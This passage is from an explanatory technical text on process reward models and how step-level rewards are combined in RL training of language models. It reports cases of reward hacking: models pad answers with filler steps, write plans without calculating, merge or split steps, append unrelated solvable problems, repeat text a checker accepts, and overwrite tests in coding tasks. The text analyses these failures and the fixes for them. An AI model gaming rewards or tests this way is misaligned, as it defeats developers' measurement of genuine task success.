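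These shares do not carry over to other settings. SamPO's answers were less than half as long as DPO's on HH but longer than DPO's on TL;DR, and Llama 3's answers did not get longer. The two causes also depend on each other. A uniform shift in log-ratios helps the model fit the data only if preferred and rejected answers differ in length, so the sum can amplify a length preference but has little effect on length when the data is balanced.

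A cleaner test would balance the preference pairs by length, as Singhal and colleagues did for reward models, and then train with the ordinary DPO loss. If the answers still grew longer, the loss would be the cause. Lu and colleagues' two subsets can't settle this, because the preferred answer was always the longer one in one subset and always the shorter one in the other.

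## Rewards for single steps and how models exploit them

DPO doesn't label which parts of an answer made people prefer it, so the network has to learn this from the preferences alone. Developers of reasoning models can instead score every step of a solution. Step scores might make gaming harder, because a check of only the final answer gives full marks to a solution that gets there through a lucky mistake. But every step also becomes another place to earn reward. How easily a model can exploit step scores depends largely on how the code combines them into the one number that training maximizes.

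### Training a process reward model

A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and a solution up to the end of a step, and scores that step. A simple rule, such as cutting at every blank line, divides the text into steps. Some PRMs estimate whether the step is correct, and others estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from there.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe the usual training for step correctness. Each labelled solution records the position of its first wrong step, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on an error. If *c*ₜ is the PRM's probability that step *t* is correct, then

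$$P(\text{first error at step } j) = (1-c_j)\prod_{t<j} c_t$$

Training raises this probability for the labelled position. If *c* is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for the first three steps and the label is on the third, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.50.

Human labels for single steps are expensive. The most widely used set, PRM800K, required 800,000 judgments to cover 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025, *ScalePRM*). Many developers therefore generate labels automatically. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that labels estimated from such attempts are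 often worse than human ones.

The eight-attempt rule often labels steps as correct even when they do nothing. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time. A filler step such as "Let me think about this" leaves that chance unchanged, so at least one of eight attempts succeeds 99.6% of the time, and the rule labels the step correct. Even a mistake that cuts the chance to 10% is labeled correct 57% of the time.

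### Sum, mean and minimum

Suppose a solution has two good steps, which the PRM scores 0.9 each, and a wrong one, which it scores −0.5. The language model then adds two harmless steps that restate the problem and score 0.9 each.

| | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 1.3 | 0.43 | −0.5 |
| With two extra steps | 3.1 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The solution is still wrong, but the sum of its step rewards has more than doubled and will keep growing with each added step. The mean also rises, though never above 0.9, and the minimum does not change.

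Reinforcement learning code sums rewards by default. Step scores do not cancel out when summed, so a model can keep collecting them without making progress, much as the bicycle agent collected bonuses by riding in circles.

### Filler steps

Gao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. A correct final answer earned 5, and each step also earned its PRM score, which was at most 1. Solutions filled up with short steps that contributed nothing, and late in training a step could be a single word or emoji. In one example, the PRM scored the real steps above 0.9 and fillers such as "ready" and "nothing" between 0.12 and 0.20. The return still came to 146 because low scores add up over many steps, and at 0.15 each, 34 fillers earn more than a correct final answer.

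The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set, in percent, when the model always picks its most probable next token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 |
| Right answer only | 30.6 |
| Plus a reward model's score for the whole answer | 30.6 |
| Plus summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.2 |
| Plus normalized step scores, after two epochs | 29.7 |
| Plus normalized step scores, after five epochs | 12.4 |
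| Plus Clip | 30.3 |
| Plus Delta | 30.7 |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

The whole-answer reward model had no effect, probably because the checker already provided the same information more accurately. Normalizing the step scores only delayed the collapse. Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions by hand to see which formulas would score the padded version higher. Formulas that penalized each step could still do so, as could formulas that divided by the number of steps.

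Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any result above zero with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a step scored 0.5 or higher receives 0, and a filler step scored 0.15 receives −0.35. Because no step receives a positive reward, adding steps can never raise the total.

### Rewards for the change in score

Delta pays for differences between neighbouring steps. With *s*ₖ for the score of step *k* in a solution of *K* steps, the reward is

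$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

For a four-step solution whose first three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. The later scores cancel when the rewards are added, so the total is the first step's score, 0.9, however many steps follow.

The order of subtraction is the reverse of that in potential-based shaping, which takes the later value minus the earlier one. With this order, the return from each step before the last is that step's own score plus the reward for the final answer, so a step earns no credit for fillers that come after it. In the example, the process part of the returns is 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.

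The guarantee is weaker than that of potential-based shaping because the total still varies with the first step's score. Delta also leaves a small incentive to continue. The last step receives no process reward, while any earlier step receives its own score, so continuing can yield up to 1 more reward than stopping. Clip removes this incentive because clipped scores are never positive.

That may be why combining Clip and Delta did best, but the differences are small. MATH has 5,000 test problems, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.65 points. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the combination beat the right-answer reward by an average of 0.4 points when the models always chose the most probable token and 1.2 points with random sampling. Bounding the step rewards clearly stopped the models from gaming them, but it is less clear that the bounded rewards were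 worth using.

### The minimum form in PURE

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that developers usually rank each solution by its worst step when they use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, but they add up the step scores in training. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest step score in training too.

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE changes the rewards and lets the program sum them as usual:

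$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

A low temperature *T* puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At *T* = 0.1, the value PURE uses, the scores 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5 become almost exactly 0, 0 and −0.5, so padding does not help. At *T* = 1, the total is −0.04, a loose approximation of the lowest score, and the two extra steps raise it to 0.20. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, a temperature of 0.1 gave an average score of 45.6, while 0.01 and 1 both gave 42.8.

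Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a wrong solution from training. Its first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. The example uses *T* = 1 and leaves out baselines and the KL penalty. The scores in the first row follow from the summed returns.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
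| Return, summed | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Return, minimum form | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

With summed scores, the update makes the planning steps more likely and the rest less likely, even though the answer is wrong. If the model had stopped after planning, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54. With the minimum form, the update discourages all nine steps and discourages the first wrong one most.

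The team trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The PRM did well on the usual tests. Using it to pick the best of 1,024 solutions solved 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 57.4% for picking the most common answer. The team trained each model with process rewards alone, with rewards for right answers alone, or with process rewards on every problem and rewards for right answers on a randomly chosen tenth.

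Training with summed rewards collapsed at step 25, whether or not it also used the right answers. By step 80, the model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training with the minimum form stayed stable past step 200. At step 270, however, the model trained with process rewards alone also showed specification gaming. Its process reward rose while its share of right answers fell sharply. The same thing eventually happened in every run that relied on the process reward model (PRM) alone.

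| Reward (minimum form for process rewards) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Process rewards only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Right answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Process rewards, right answers for a tenth | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

These are average scores at each run's best checkpoint, so they do not include the later damage from gaming. Runs with process rewards needed about 30% as many training steps as the run rewarded only for right answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, one of the benchmarks.

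The mixed reward had the best average, 53.3%, largely because of one small test. On the 40 problems of AMC23, the mixed run scored 82.5% and the other two runs each scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the mixed run averaged 46.0% and the other two averaged 45.4% and 45.3%. A better argument for also rewarding right answers is that training stayed stable, whereas the process-only run broke down.

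### Three exploits in PURE

When trained on the sum of its step rewards, the model wrote solutions that consisted only of plans. When asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it listed seven steps that each named an identity to apply, but it never calculated anything. The steps of a plan score well because they contain little that can be wrong.

A model could exploit the baseline by writing its solution as one giant step. In one version, the code subtracted the average step reward of the other answers to the problem once for every step. If that average is 0.2 and a solution's transformed rewards total 0.6 however it is divided, the total after subtraction is 0.4 with one step and 0 with three.

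| Number of steps | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 |

As long as the average is positive, each additional step carries a penalty of 0.2. The model learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps and wrote its whole solution as one long step. In a published example, a geometry solution written this way arrives at √545 when the answer is 30. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by spreading the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum answer length, so the number of steps no longer affects it.

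Runs with process rewards alone eventually produced answers such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or no text at all. The process reward model (PRM) scores each step from the text before it, so its score can't reflect whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues blame this design, but using the lowest step score as the answer's reward also encourages the exploit. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so this method favors short answers, much as summing the scores favors padding. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution avoids low scores about 60% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-step greeting.

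Providing the right answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the empty answers, but models can exploit a checker too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, highly repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct. When they gave such answers a reward of zero, the model repeated itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed. The PRM did not penalize repetition either, because its training data had no examples of it.

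### Appended, multiplied and merged steps in ScalePRM

Rahman and colleagues built their PRM without human labels or known answers. A language model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. The PRM judges every step in writing, with or without an explanation, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The team used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tried several ways of turning its output into a reward.

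| Reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Final verdict only, without format checks | Append an unrelated problem that it could solve |
| 0.4 × share of steps marked correct + 0.6 × verdict | Split the work into more steps |
| Advantage from the verdict, kept only on steps whose mark agrees with it | Split the work into more steps |
| Advantage from the verdict, mixed with step rewards divided by the number of steps | Merge everything into one step |

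The model exploited a reward for the whole answer by appending problems to its answers. In one example, it answered a question about walking speed incorrectly and then correctly multiplied a matrix by −½. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave full marks. With PRMs that checked each step, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. A reward model that gave only a verdict was not exploited until about step 400. Checking each step therefore did not prevent the exploit, but it was prevented by a format rule that required exactly one final answer and no text after it.

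Splitting a solution into more steps increased the reward because it raises the share of correct steps. With one wrong step in five, the share is 0.8, and with one in twenty it is 0.95. The higher share adds only 0.06 to the reward, but when all 16 answers to a problem are right, GRPO's normalization turns such small differences into full-sized advantages. The model solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. Both solutions were right, but the later one used separate steps for remarks such as "The sum is 21 + 49 = 70".

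When the reward keeps only matching advantages, a step in a failed solution gets a penalty only if the PRM marks it wrong. The PRM found few errors in very long solutions, so the model could avoid most of the penalty for a failed solution by making it longer. GRPO's length bias may have added to this incentive.

Merging came from a reward of +1/*K* for each correct step and −1/*K* for each wrong one, where *K* is the number of steps. The code then subtracts the average step reward over all the solutions in the group from each step's reward. This subtraction explains the merging better than the division by *K*, which Rahman and colleagues give as the cause. Before the subtraction, ten correct steps and a single correct step both total 1. If the average is 0.1, the ten steps then total 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, while the single step totals 0.9. The step-level baseline in PURE makes the same mistake.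 The division also contributes, because tokens late in a ten-step solution get only the rewards still to come, while every token in a merged solution gets the full amount.

With format checks in place, the verdict of the PRM that explains its judgments worked well as a reward. The trained model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. Averaged over 16 attempts per problem, the scores were 45.2% and 41.4%. This reward gives every token the same advantage, so the gain comes from a judge that examines the steps, not from rewarding each step separately. On three of the benchmarks, keeping only matching advantages did better still (44.0% compared with 41.1%). The runaway step counts that Rahman and colleagues saw with that method occurred in runs without a penalty on the number of steps.

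### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it requires a separate pipeline. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the team used only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format.

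The difficulty of defining a step is specific to process rewards. It can be serious, as in PURE, where the policy decides where to put the blank lines that separate steps. Reward hacking also occurs with other kinds of reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run with a learned reward for helpfulness in which the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell.

A finer reward that uses no learned model is a better test of whether the unit being rewarded matters by itself. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied coding tasks where a model could cheat by overwriting the tests. They found that rewarding the model for the share of tests passed, instead of only for passing all of them, delayed cheating slightly but not significantly and left its final level about the same.

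### Process rewards that worked in 2026

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without any labels. They took solutions from PRM800K, inserted a plus sign after each step up to a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error, and used an ordinary language model to estimate how probable those signs were. The PRM learned to choose the most plausible position for the error. Policies trained with it as the reward still gamed it, but less often and less severely than they gamed a PRM trained on the human labels for the same dataset. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, final accuracy was 4% higher than after training on known answers. The unsupervised PRM was only about as good as supervised ones at choosing among finished solutions, so that common test is a poor guide to how well a PRM will resist a policy trained against it.

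Another approach is to use process rewards only at the start. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with GRPO and a judge that scored each turn, rewarding useful habits such as inspecting the footage. With a fixed weight on these scores, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished edit fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before it produced a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The average score was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training with only the reward for the finished edit, so the process rewards brought little measurable gain.

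In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the process reward conditional on the outcome. They trained models that compare two answers, write a critique and name the better one. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for bad reasons. Even strong models gave flawed critiques in 20 to 30% of the cases where they chose correctly. The reward was 0 for a wrong choice, however good the critique, and 1 for a right choice, plus up to 1 more if the critique matched the main points of a human one. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did better with this reward than with a reward for the choice alone.

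The formula for combining the parts mattered here too. Wang and colleagues measured the match with the F1 score because they found that recall, the share of the human's points that the critique mentions, tends to lead to reward hacking. A critique that lists 20 complaints, including both of the human's points, has a recall of 100%. Its F1 score is only 0.18, because F1 also accounts for how many of the complaints are relevant. The process reward required an F1 of 0.5.
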